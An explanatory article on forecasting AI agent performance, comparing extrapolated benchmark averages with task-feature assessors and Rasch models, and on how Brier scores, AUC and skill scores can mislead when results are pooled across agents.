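# Predicting AI agent performance from task features versus extrapolating average benchmark scores

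## What is being predicted, and what does extrapolating an average mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI systems. They usually report the result as a single number, the share of tasks the system completed, and readers tend to treat that number as a forecast. If a system completed 60% of the benchmark, they expect it to complete about 60% of new tasks. This practice is average extrapolation. The alternative is a feature model, also called an assessor, which is a separate statistical model trained on past results. It estimates the chance of success on a particular task from measurable properties of that task, such as its length or the size of the code base.

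Many of these systems are agents, meaning AI systems that act over several steps. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. The same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent.

### The results table and the targets

Both methods start from a table with one row per agent and one column per task. A cell contains 1 if the agent completed the task, 0 if it failed, and is empty if nobody ran the agent on that task. In the invented example below, benchmark P consists of short repairs to small programs, and benchmark Q consists of longer tasks in large programs.

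| Agent | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Real tables are larger and have more gaps. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) uses data on 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks (a rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task). Recording each result as a one or a zero is also a simplification, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analyses 45,769 software tasks that a single agent attempted an average of 4.8 times each. The agent passed 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, failed 32.5% on every attempt, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%. When results are mixed, the task's properties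 can't be used to predict which runs will fail.

The question mark in the table stands for one agent's result on one new task, which is the narrowest prediction target. A company choosing between agents may care more about an agent's average on a new set of tasks. A developer planning its next system wants to predict the results of an agent that hasn't been built and so has no row in the table. The forecaster must then rely on earlier systems and on plans, such as how much computing power the developer intends to use for training. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposed a vocabulary for the field, sorts these targets by granularity (a single instance or a batch) and by whether the system is hypothetical.

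Averaging predictions for single tasks gives a prediction for the whole set, but a set's average score isn't enough to predict how an agent will do on each task. An agent that completes 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If three quarters of the next set are long, it will score about 45% (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3), so extrapolating the 60% gives a forecast 15 points too high. If the mix stays the same, the old average is a good forecast of the new one, and task features add little.

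### Which average?

The table allows several averages, and they disagree about the missing cell.

| Average over | Calculation | Forecast for agent A on Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| every filled cell | 12/20 | 0.60 |
| agent A's row | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| task Q3's column | 0/2 | 0.00 |
| benchmark Q, all agents | 2/8 | 0.25 |
| agent A on benchmark Q | 1/2 | 0.50 |

People who extrapolate "the" average usually mean the row average, and *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) calls this the usual approach. The row average ignores that both other agents failed Q3. The column average includes those failures but ignores A's better record. It also depends on B and C having already tried Q3, so it can't be calculated for a task that no agent has attempted.

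One can also combine the two. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used as a baseline the overall average plus one offset for the language model and one for the task. With offsets read straight off the row and the column, the forecast for the missing cell is 0.60 + 0.23 − 0.60 = 0.23. (Ye and colleagues fitted their offsets by least squares, and each of their cells held a model's score on a whole set of questions.)

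Burnell and colleagues object to all such numbers because they depend on the choice of test items as well as on the agent. They imagine an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. The testers then add 1,000 trials in which the reward lies directly in front of the agent. If the agent passes all of these, its success rate rises from 50% to 95%, though it navigates no better than before.

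Their other example is a self-driving car that completes 62.5% of its journeys safely. A car with that record might drive almost perfectly in good visibility and fail on winding roads in heavy fog. Another car with the same record might crash now and then in any weather. A passenger could avoid the first car's failures by staying at home when it is foggy, but could not plan around the second car's crashes, which follow no visible pattern. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* extends the example to six cars, all with the same 62.5% record. Knowing how winding the road is is enough to predict car A's failures, and knowing how foggy it is is enough for car B's. Cars C and D require both features. For cars E and F, simple formulas that use both features still predict poorly. Features therefore predict better than the average only when failures depend on something that someone has measured.

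### Task features, and who has them

A task feature is a property of a task that one can measure without running the agent. Burnell and colleagues distinguish relevant features, which should affect success, from irrelevant ones, which should not. In driving, for example, fog is relevant but an obstacle's colour is not, so a car that hits more green obstacles than yellow ones has a robustness problem.

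Some features can be counted, such as the number of files in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code), the depth of its directories, the length of the prompt and the number of pronouns per sentence. Al-Haque and Johnson use all of these. Other features require judgement. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 scales for rating the demands of a test item, each with a written rubric. In *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues use a language model to grade coding tasks on features such as how much specialist knowledge they require, from 1 (a fix that anyone could make) to 5 (a fix that involves obscure interfaces or protocols).

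Which features can be used for a prediction depends on when they become available, and to whom. Ge and colleagues rank their sources of features by access. Everyone has the problem statement, and any agent can inspect the repository. The benchmark's designer has the tests that grade the work but may not show them to the agent, and only some benchmarks publish a reference solution. Al-Haque and Johnson draw one of their three groups of features from that solution, including the number of lines it deletes and the number of separate places it edits. A designer can use these to estimate a new task's difficulty before paying for runs. A programmer about to give an agent a real bug cannot, because no solution exists yet. Yet Al-Haque and Johnson hope to help developers ask "how good is this agent on tasks like this one", and a developer can answer that only from features of the repository and the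 prompt. Task length, if it means the time a skilled person needs, falls in between, because someone has to do the task first or guess.

### Ability and difficulty

The Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams, puts the row and the column into one formula. Each agent receives one number, its ability, and each task receives one number, its difficulty. Then

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

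The function σ turns any number into a probability. An agent of ability 1.5 facing a task of difficulty 0.5 has a predicted chance of success of σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. On a task of difficulty 2.5, the same agent's chance is σ(−1) = 0.27. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The prediction depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Krsteski and Meyer fix the scale by centring the abilities at zero.

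Researchers fit the model by choosing the numbers that best account for the ones and zeros in the table. A task's fitted difficulty therefore reflects whatever made agents fail, which, as Krsteski and Meyer point out, can include an overly strict grader or the task being infeasible. A task with an empty column has no fitted difficulty, so Ge and colleagues predict its difficulty from the task's features and put the prediction into the formula.

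The formula assigns the same ability to any two agents that completed the same number of tasks from the same full list, so it predicts the same chance of success for both on any given future task. It would not distinguish cars A and B, although one fails on bends and the other in fog. A feature model that also receives the agent's identity can learn the difference.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the agent succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, gives the baseline for extrapolating an average. A constant forecast equal to the success rate q scores q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time but only 0.09 for one that succeeds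 nine times in ten, so a low Brier score may mean only that the agent rarely fails.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A forecast of 0.9 for every run of the easier task and 0.1 for every run of the harder one orders 81 of the 100 success-failure pairs correctly, ties 18 and gets 1 wrong, so its AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. That score comes entirely from telling the easier task from the harder one. Among the runs of either task alone, every pair is a tie,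 so the AUC is 0.50 and the forecast can't help identify which runs will fail.

A forecast is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of 100 runs a 0.7 probability of success, about 70 should succeed; if only 50 do, the forecast is 20 percentage points too high. The agent's average over all 20 Django runs, 0.5, is perfectly calibrated on those runs because exactly half succeeded. But its AUC is 0.50, which means it ranks successes above failures no better than chance, and its Brier score of 0.25 is worse than the task-by-task forecast's 0.09.

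Conversely, a badly calibrated assessor can have a high AUC, as Pacchiardi and colleagues warn, because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving the two forecasts, to 0.45 and 0.05, leaves the AUC at 0.90 but worsens the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.19. Al-Haque and Johnson found a mild case of this. Two of their models tied on AUC, but one model's low and middling forecasts were consistently higher than the observed success rates.

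### Holding out data

To test a forecasting method, researchers hide part of the table of results, fit the method to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden results. The part they hide determines which question they answer and which averages a feature model has to outperform.

| Hidden | Question | Averages still available |
|---|---|---|
| scattered cells | What belongs in the gaps of a mostly full table? | all of them |
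| whole tasks | How will a tested agent do on a new task of a familiar kind? | overall, agent, benchmark, agent on that benchmark |
| whole agents | How will a new agent do on tasks that others have tried? | overall, task, benchmark |
| a whole benchmark | How will a tested agent do on an unfamiliar kind of work? | overall and agent, both from other benchmarks |

Ge and colleagues ran all four kinds of test and used a different baseline for each of the last three. They used the agent's own average for new tasks, the task's average for new agents, and the language model's success rate on other benchmarks, whatever the scaffold, for a new benchmark. Their "new" agents were new pairings of a language model and a scaffold that each appeared somewhere in the training data, so this test does not cover agents built on a language model absent from that data.

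Hiding scattered cells in the table of results is a weak test of task features, because other agents' results on the same task stay visible, and a column average or a fitted Rasch difficulty already contains much of what the features could contribute. When a task's whole column is hidden, predictions for that task have to rely on its features. Krsteski and Meyer hide whole tasks in two ways. In K-fold testing, they divide the tasks into K groups and hide each group in turn, so the hidden tasks come from the same sources as the training tasks (in-distribution). In leave-one-benchmark-out testing, they hide all the tasks from one source (out-of-distribution).

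Measured accuracy depends on which records are hidden from the predictor. When Ye and colleagues hid random records, a small neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in language models' scores. That test was fairly easy, because the training data could include the same model on the same task with one more or one fewer worked example in the prompt. When they hid every result of certain model families on certain tasks, the network explained 86%. Each family and each task still appeared somewhere in the training data, so the 86% does not measure how well the network would predict scores on a task that no model had attempted.

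## How much can task features add in principle, and which score shows it?

With the Brier score, one can work out how far task features could improve on an agent's average before training any model.

### The largest possible gain

Suppose an agent completes a share p of all tasks, and a forecaster gives every task the same probability c. A success then costs (1 − c)² and a failure costs c², so the expected score is

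p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The best constant is c = p, the agent's average, which scores p(1 − p).

Now suppose the forecaster also sees each task's features, X, and knows the agent's true success rate among tasks with those features, r(X) = P(success | X). Within each such group of tasks the same reasoning applies, so the best forecast is r(X) and its score is r(X)(1 − r(X)). The average over all tasks is

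E[r(X)(1 − r(X))] = p − E[r(X)²] = p(1 − p) − Var(r(X)).

The last step holds because r(X) has mean p, so the variance of r(X) is E[r(X)²] − p². Using the features perfectly therefore lowers the score by the variance of the success rate across groups of tasks.

Take again the agent that completes 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, on a test with equal numbers of both.

| Tasks | Success rate | Brier score when forecasting 0.6 | Brier score when forecasting the group's own rate |
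|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Long | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The gain is 0.09. Both success rates lie 0.3 from the average, so their variance is 0.3² = 0.09 as well.

Because the variance squares the differences, small ones add little. If the agent completed 65% of short tasks and 55% of long ones, knowing a task's length would improve the score by only 0.0025. A large difference also adds little when one group contains few of the tasks. For two groups with shares s and 1 − s and success rates that differ by d, the gain is s(1 − s)d². With the original 60-point difference but only 5% long tasks, the gain is 0.017.

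Further features might explain part of the remaining 0.15. If the forecaster knows the true rates, an extra feature cannot lower the variance of r(X). But some of the remainder may be chance, which no feature can remove. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an event with a known probability of 0.7, for which the best possible forecast still has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

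Repeated runs show roughly how much of the Brier score is due to chance. In Al-Haque and Johnson's software data, the agent had mixed results on 17.7% of tasks. If its results on the other tasks never varied, chance would account for at most 0.177 × 0.25 = 0.04 of the score, and properties of the tasks would account for the rest. That figure is probably too low, because variation can go unseen in a few attempts. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row. For this reason, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues warn that the share of mixed results depends on the number of attempts recorded.

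### When the task mix changes

If the forecaster wants only the agent's average on a new set of tasks, features add nothing unless the task mix changes, however strongly they affect single tasks. (In a small set, the mix can change by chance. Ten tasks from the same source might happen to include seven short ones, and a forecaster who looked at them would expect 72% successes.)

If only 20% of the new tasks are short, the true success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the old average is 18 points too high. The forecaster can correct for this by counting the short tasks, without running the agent on any new task. Forecasting 0.6 for every task now gives a Brier score of 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.18² = 0.276, while forecasting by length gives 0.186. The term 0.18² = 0.032 is the squared gap between the mean forecast and the mean outcome. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of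 the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, lists this gap as a separate part of the Brier score called "calibration in the large".

Reweighting by length assumes that the agent still completes 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. Suppose the new long tasks are in an unfamiliar programming language and the agent completes only 10% of them. The true rate is then 26%, so the reweighted forecast of 42% is 16 points too high, though still much closer than 60%.

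Suppose instead that the new long tasks are repetitive, and the agent completes 65% of them. The true rate is then 70%, so the reweighted forecast is 28 points too low, while the old average is only 10 points too low. The old long tasks were hard because of something that usually went with length, rather than length itself, and the new tasks lack it. The forecaster can't detect this from length alone and needs some results on the new tasks.

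With the repetitive tasks, the old average is the better of the two forecasts, so Pacchiardi and colleagues go too far when they call it useless, as a general rule, to extrapolate accuracy from one benchmark to another. Their own assessors did worse on an unfamiliar benchmark. Features help on unfamiliar tasks only if their relation to success carries over, and finding out whether it does requires a test on such tasks.

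### The cost of estimation

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the true success rates. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate these rates from past runs. If a group's true success rate is r and the forecaster has seen n runs on different tasks from that group, the observed rate has a variance of r(1 − r)/n. This raises the expected Brier score by the same amount, from r(1 − r) to r(1 − r)(1 + 1/n).

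With ten runs on short tasks and ten on long ones, estimation error adds little to either score. The length forecast scores 0.15 + 0.015 = 0.165. The average, estimated from all 20 runs, scores 0.24 + 0.012 = 0.252.

Estimation error grows quickly with the number of features, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. Suppose the forecaster adds five features that have no effect on success, bringing the number of groups to 64. With 64 runs, one in each group, every forecast is either 0 or 1, and the expected score is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The plain average, estimated from the same 64 runs, does better at 0.244, even though it ignores all six features, including the one that matters a great deal.

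A weak feature can give worse forecasts than the average, even when it is the only feature used. If the success rates for two task lengths are 65% and 55%, the possible gain is 0.0025, and the forecaster needs about 47 runs on tasks of each length before splitting the tasks by length works better than using the average.

Most feature models fit one weight per feature and add up the effects, instead of estimating a separate rate for every combination of features. This takes far fewer runs, but the predictions are inaccurate if the effects don't add. Ge and colleagues also penalise large weights (ridge regression) and choose the size of the penalty by testing on parts of the training data. As the penalty grows, the predicted difficulties of all tasks converge on a single value, and the forecast comes to depend only on the agent's ability. The penalty therefore moves the model back towards the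 average when the features are too noisy to use.

Adding noisy features can make predictions worse in practice. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) predicted whether small language models would solve mathematics problems. The baseline used each problem's topic, human difficulty rating, five simple counts from its text, and which model was attempting it, all known before the run. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of the model's reasoning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.85 for one of two outcomes and lowered it from 0.88 to 0.78 for the other. The test set had only 17 problems, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that for weak language models, their richest features predicted less well than simple word counts. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the assessor had learned chance patterns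 in the training data.

The possible gain and the errors that reduce it both appear in a standard breakdown of the Brier score:

Brier score = p(1 − p) − resolution + calibration error.

Resolution is the variance of the true success rate across tasks that received different forecasts. Calibration error is the mean squared gap between each forecast and the true success rate of the tasks that received it. Forecasting the average success rate for every task scores p(1 − p), so a forecast beats the average only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out. For the two Django tasks with the halved forecasts, the resolution is 0.16 and the calibration error is 0.10, so these forecasts beat the average despite being badly calibrated.

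*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that the same breakdown holds for every strictly proper score, not only squared error. A score is strictly proper if forecasters do best, on average, only by stating their true estimate. One such score is the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened. In the example of short and long tasks, it falls from 0.67 when the forecast is the average to 0.47 when the forecast uses task length.

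### Scores relative to the average

A gain of 0.09 is large for an agent that averages 60% but impossible for one that averages 95%, because forecasting 95% for every task already gives a Brier score of 0.0475. The Brier skill score, common in weather forecasting, adjusts for this difference so that agents can be compared. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the Brier score from forecasting the average. For the length forecast it is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375, so knowing the length removes 37.5% of the error from forecasting the average.

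Pacchiardi and colleagues use a related score by the statistician Robert Winkler. Let c be the agent's average and a the forecast for one task. Winkler's score for that task is

(squared error of c − squared error of a) / D,

where D is c² if a is at or below the average and (1 − c)² if a is above it. The score for the whole test is the mean over tasks. Always forecasting the average scores 0, because the numerator is always 0. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a negative score means that the forecast did worse than the average.

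In the running example, c = 0.6. The forecast of 0.9 for short tasks lies above the average, so D = 0.16, and the expected score on those tasks is 0.09/0.16 = 0.56. For long tasks D = 0.36 and the expected score is 0.09/0.36 = 0.25. The mean is 0.41. (The best assessors that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained reached about 0.15.)

Because D differs on the two sides of the average, Winkler's score and the Brier score can rank forecasts differently. Suppose two equally large groups of tasks have success rates of 0.70 and 0.50, and an assessor forecasts 0.83 and 0.50. Its Brier score is 0.238, slightly better than the 0.240 from forecasting the average for every task. But its Winkler score is slightly negative, at −0.008, because the error in the forecast above the average counts for more. A Winkler score very close to 0 therefore doesn't reliably show whether features help or hurt.

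Both scores also depend on where the average comes from. Hamill and Juras (2006) note in *Measuring forecast skill* that the average should ideally come from independent data, although forecasters commonly compute it from the test observations. The choice matters when the task mix changes. On the set with 20% short tasks, the length forecast has a skill score of 0.33 against the old average of 60%, which a forecaster would have had, and 0.24 against the new set's own average of 42%, which nobody knew in advance. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of anticipating the change.

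### Why AUC over many agents can mislead

Research on agents commonly reports AUC. Using an agent's average score as the prediction for every task always gives an AUC of 0.5 on that agent's own results, but not when researchers pool the results of many agents.

Krsteski and Meyer demonstrated the problem in August 2026. They fitted the Rasch model to their results from 17 benchmarks, then kept the agents' abilities but replaced the tasks' difficulties with cruder estimates.

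| Difficulty assigned to each task | Pooled AUC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| The average difficulty of its benchmark | 0.806 | 0.519 |
| The same number for every task | 0.715 | undefined |
| Fitted difficulties, shuffled | 0.610 | −0.011 |

An AUC of 0.715 looks like moderate success at prediction, yet a forecaster can reach it while treating all tasks as equally hard. To see why, write θ for ability and β for difficulty. The Rasch model orders its forecasts by θ − β. Take a random success, by agent a on task t, and a random failure, by agent a′ on task t′. Leaving ties aside,

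AUC = P(θₐ − βₜ > θₐ′ − βₜ′) = P(θₐ − θₐ′ > βₜ − βₜ′).

If all tasks are equally difficult, the right-hand side of the last inequality is 0 and the AUC becomes P(θₐ > θₐ′), the chance that the agent that succeeded is stronger than the agent that failed. This chance is above one half because stronger agents succeed more often.

Suppose one agent completes eight of ten tasks and another completes two of ten, and the forecaster predicts each agent's average success rate for all of its tasks. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 success-failure pairs. In 64 pairs, the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, so the forecast ranks them correctly. In 4 pairs, the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed, so the forecast ranks them incorrectly. The other 32 pairs compare an agent with itself and are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80, although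 the AUC for either agent alone is 0.5.

Bulut's general rule is that a pooled AUC is an average of the within-group and between-group AUCs, weighted by each kind's share of success-failure pairs. In the example, 32% of pairs compare two runs of the same agent. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, which cover 497 agents, the share would be at most about 1 in 500 if every agent had the same number of runs. Almost the whole pooled score would then come from comparisons between agents, so the AUC of 0.5 that an average score gets within each agent would barely affect it.

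The other rows of the table follow from the same inequality. Assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty helps because some benchmarks are much harder than others, but it does not help distinguish between two tasks from the same benchmark. Shuffled difficulties are worse than equal ones because they add noise to the comparison of abilities, but differences in ability still affect the predictions enough to keep the AUC above 0.5.

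The score an uninformative forecast can reach also depends on which data the researchers held out. In Ge and colleagues' tests on new tasks, forecasting each agent's own average gave pooled AUCs between 0.66 and 0.73 on four coding benchmarks. For new agents, forecasting each task's average gave 0.85 and 0.84 on the two benchmarks tested. For whole new benchmarks, forecasting the language model's average on other benchmarks gave only 0.57 and 0.64. An AUC of 0.75 would therefore clearly beat the baseline for new benchmarks but fall short of it for new agents. Ge and colleagues report these baselines alongside their own results, so Krsteski and Meyer's objection applies to anyone who compares the AUCs with 0.5, but much less to the comparisons in the paper.

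The Brier score has the same weakness if forecasts are compared with a single average for all agents. In the example with two agents, the overall average of 0.5 scores 0.25, while each agent's own average scores 0.16. The gain of 0.09 is again a variance of success rates, but across agents, and task features contribute nothing to it. Hamill and Juras found the same problem in weather forecasting. They imagined two islands with different climates, where forecasters know only the local long-run odds. On the pooled data, both the Brier skill score and the AUC showed skill, which increased with the difference between the climates. They fix this by comparing each island's forecasts with that island's own average before combining the scores.

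Differences in pooling can also make one method look better than another. Pelánek's *Measuring Predictive Performance of User Models* describes a case from research on predicting whether students using educational software will answer correctly. A deep-learning model appeared to improve greatly on earlier results for the same data. But its developers had calculated one AUC over all answers, while the earlier researchers had averaged separate AUCs for each skill. Pelánek thinks this difference probably explains much of the improvement.

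Averaging separate AUCs has drawbacks too. Unless the average is weighted, a group with two tasks counts as much as a group with two thousand. AUC is undefined when every outcome in a group is the same, so an agent that fails every task on a benchmark drops out of the average, even if the assessor confidently predicted success.

### Ranking tasks within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer avoid this problem by leaving the agents out and scoring the predicted difficulties directly. They first standardise the fitted difficulties within each benchmark, by subtracting the benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a predictor gains nothing from recognising that a task comes from a hard benchmark. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and standardised difficulty, which is 1 if the two put the tasks in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated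 and −1 if one reverses the other. Their best predictor reached 0.40 for tasks from familiar benchmarks.

Standardising is essential because benchmark averages, which contain no information about individual tasks, still have a rank correlation of 0.519 with the raw difficulties, as the table shows.

They also report pairwise accuracy, the share of task pairs from the same benchmark that the predictor puts in the right order. They count ties as wrong, so giving every task in a benchmark the same difficulty scores 0. Shuffled difficulties are equally useless for ranking but score 0.5, so 0.5 is the baseline to beat.

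Rank correlation suits Krsteski and Meyer's purpose of helping benchmark designers choose among candidate tasks. It is less suitable for deciding whether to give a task to an agent because, like AUC, it ignores calibration. It also measures agreement with fitted difficulties, which can reflect a faulty grader as well as a hard task. A company whose work is as varied as several benchmarks combined does benefit from knowing which kinds of work are hard, so a fair test for that company keeps the differences between benchmarks and lets the average-based forecast use them too.

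The differences that should count depend on the decision. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues study monitors that track an agent during a run and predict whether that run will fail. As in the Django example, a forecast based only on each task's failure rate is useless for that purpose, though it reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.945 in their data. The same forecast would be excellent for choosing which tasks to give the agent.

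### Baselines for a fair comparison

A feature model should have to beat the best forecast its user could make without it. That forecast depends on the results already available.

| Baseline | When to include it | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past average | The agent has past results | The model only separates strong agents from weak ones |
| The language model's average in other scaffolds or on other benchmarks | The agent or the benchmark is new | The model only recognises a strong language model |
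| The agent's average on the same benchmark | The benchmark has past results | The model only separates easy benchmarks from hard ones |
| The task's average over other agents | Others have attempted the task | Past results already show how hard the task is |
| The old average reweighted by one obvious feature, such as length | The task mix has changed | One feature does all the work |
| The length of the task's text | Always | The model only detects long descriptions |
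| Random numbers in place of features | Always | The apparent gain comes from the fitting procedure |

Krsteski and Meyer include both text length and random numbers as baselines. Bulut argues that a predictor that uses data from the run should also be compared with a forecast based on the task alone, or else be scored only among attempts at the same problem.

The forecaster should calculate every average from the training data. Averages over small groups are noisy, so an agent's average over three tasks from a benchmark may well predict worse than its average over all tasks. A fair comparison uses whichever of the two averages did better on held-out training data, or a blend of them, because beating only a badly estimated average is not evidence that features are needed.

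Both Ge and colleagues and Krsteski and Meyer compare their predictors with a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including those the predictors could not see, which gives a rough ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that people have checked, this model has an AUC of 0.945 and the agent's average has 0.718, so a feature model that predicts difficulty could gain up to 0.227. The true ceiling for forecasts made in advance is somewhat lower, because the fitted difficulties also reflect luck in the runs being forecast. But a model outside the Rasch family could in principle score higher if it learned that different agents fail on different kinds of task.

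## What did the first direct comparison find?

Burnell and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the two methods in 2022, using results from a competition for simulated animals. They reported an error rate of 33.6% for extrapolating each agent's average and 20.6% for a model using three simple features. Their other published figures suggest the real gain was much smaller.

### The competition and the features

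The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 tested agents on tasks taken mostly from research on animal cognition. Each agent saw a simulated three-dimensional arena as pixels, could move forwards or backwards and turn left or right, and had to collect a reward before time ran out. Developers knew which objects might appear but saw none of the tasks until the competition ended.

Burnell and colleagues used the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent only has to reach a reward in an open arena. The agents did too poorly on the harder tasks for those tasks to be useful. Most of the agents had learned by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and error.

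The researchers coded five features of each task by hand. They expected three of them to affect success and two to make no difference.

| Feature | Expected to matter? | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward | yes | −0.12 |
| More distant reward | yes | −0.20 |
| Reward behind the agent rather than in front | yes | −0.19 |
| Colour of the reward (green or yellow) | no | −0.08 |
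| Side the reward is on (left or right) | no | 0.02 |

All five correlations are weak, and colour's is not far below size's. But Burnell and colleagues chose the relevant features by theory, and they argue for keeping any feature that ought to affect difficulty, even if its correlation is low. Two of the three relevant features, distance and position behind the agent, correlate with each other at 0.55, so using both adds less than their separate correlations suggest.

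### Characteristic grids

Burnell and colleagues introduced a plot called an agent characteristic grid to show where an agent fails. One axis is the size of the reward and the other is its distance, each divided into a few ranges. Each cell's colour shows the agent's success rate on the tasks in that cell, and a number shows how many tasks there were.

Their main example is two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, which they describe as having similar success rates. Juohmaru does well when rewards are large and close, and does badly otherwise, while Sparklemotion's successes and failures are scattered over the whole grid. Juohmaru may be the better agent to deploy because a user could keep it to tasks within its limits.

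The two averages match only loosely, however. On 69 simple tasks from the competition, Juohmaru succeeded 54% of the time and Sparklemotion 36%. A third agent, daydayup, came closer to Juohmaru, at 52%. Its failures depend mainly on size, while Juohmaru's depend on both size and distance.

The grids also allow a summary score that is less sensitive to the choice of tasks. Burnell and colleagues define an agent's capability as the mean of its success rates in all cells that contain at least one task. The 1,000 easy trials in their navigation example would all fall in one cell and barely change the capability. But the score can be noisy, because a cell with one task counts as much as a cell with twenty, and it leaves out empty cells. Most rewards in the 99 tasks were between 20 and 35 units away, with none between 5 and 10 or between 45 and 50. Across the 68 agents, capability and the plain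 success rate had a correlation of 0.96, so the two scores rank agents similarly on these tasks.

Grids for the supposedly irrelevant features can reveal quirks in individual agents. Sparklemotion is again the example, but an uncertain one, because the main text says it copes with rewards on its left and fails with those on its right, while the appendix says the opposite.

### The comparison

Burnell and colleagues then set aside 25% of the results and used the other 75% to predict them in five ways. The first always predicted success. Two used averages, one over all agents and one for the specific agent. The last two used C5.0, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether the reward is more than a certain distance away, and uses the success rate of past cases with the same answers as its forecast. Both trees also received the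 agent's identity, so they could learn different rules for different agents.

| Forecast | Error rate | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always success | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Average over all agents | 48.0% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| The agent's own average | 33.6% | 34.9% | 17.6% |
| Tree with all features | 19.7% | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Tree with the three relevant features | 20.6% | 30.2% | 15.4% |

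Burnell and colleagues emphasise the first column, where predicting with the tree with all features gives 41% fewer errors than predicting with the agent's own average. The Brier score, shown as a percentage in the last column, falls by only 16%.

### Why the error rates are not comparable

Counting errors requires turning each probability into a prediction of success or failure. One can round it, so that any forecast above 50% becomes "success", or guess at random using the forecast probability, so that a forecast of 70% becomes "success" seven times in ten. Rounding makes fewer errors. If the forecast for every task is 70% and the agent succeeds on 70% of them, rounding is wrong 30% of the time, while random guessing is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

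The table indicates that the averages were turned into random guesses and the trees' forecasts were rounded. The average over all agents is about 55%. Rounding it would predict success every time and give the same 45.3% error rate as the first row, but the reported figure is 48.0%. Random guessing has an expected error rate equal to the mean absolute error. For example, a 70% forecast leads to a guess of success 70% of the time, so the guess is wrong 30% of the time when the agent succeeds and 70% of the time when it fails. Both averages have error rates within two points of their mean absolute errors, a gap that chance could produce with roughly 1,700 guesses. The trees' error rates are almost ten points below their mean absolute errors, too large a gap to be chance.

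This is an inference from the published table. It is consistent with the note beneath the table that models "may behave stochastically" in the error column. Checking the code that the researchers released with the paper would confirm or refute it.

The table also limits what the error rate would have been if the agents' averages had been rounded too. An agent with success rate p contributes p(1 − p) to the squared error and, after rounding, the smaller of p and 1 − p to the error rate. With a squared error of 17.6%, the rounded error rate could be anywhere from 23%, if every agent succeeds either 23% or 77% of the time, to 35%, if about 70% of the agents succeed exactly half the time and the rest always succeed or always fail. The 68 agents' success rates on the 69 simple tasks would give a rounded error rate of about 22%, with a squared error of 15.7%. The rounded error rate for the 99 tasks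 was therefore probably around 25%, which would mean the tree with all features made about a fifth fewer errors than the agents' averages, rather than two fifths fewer.

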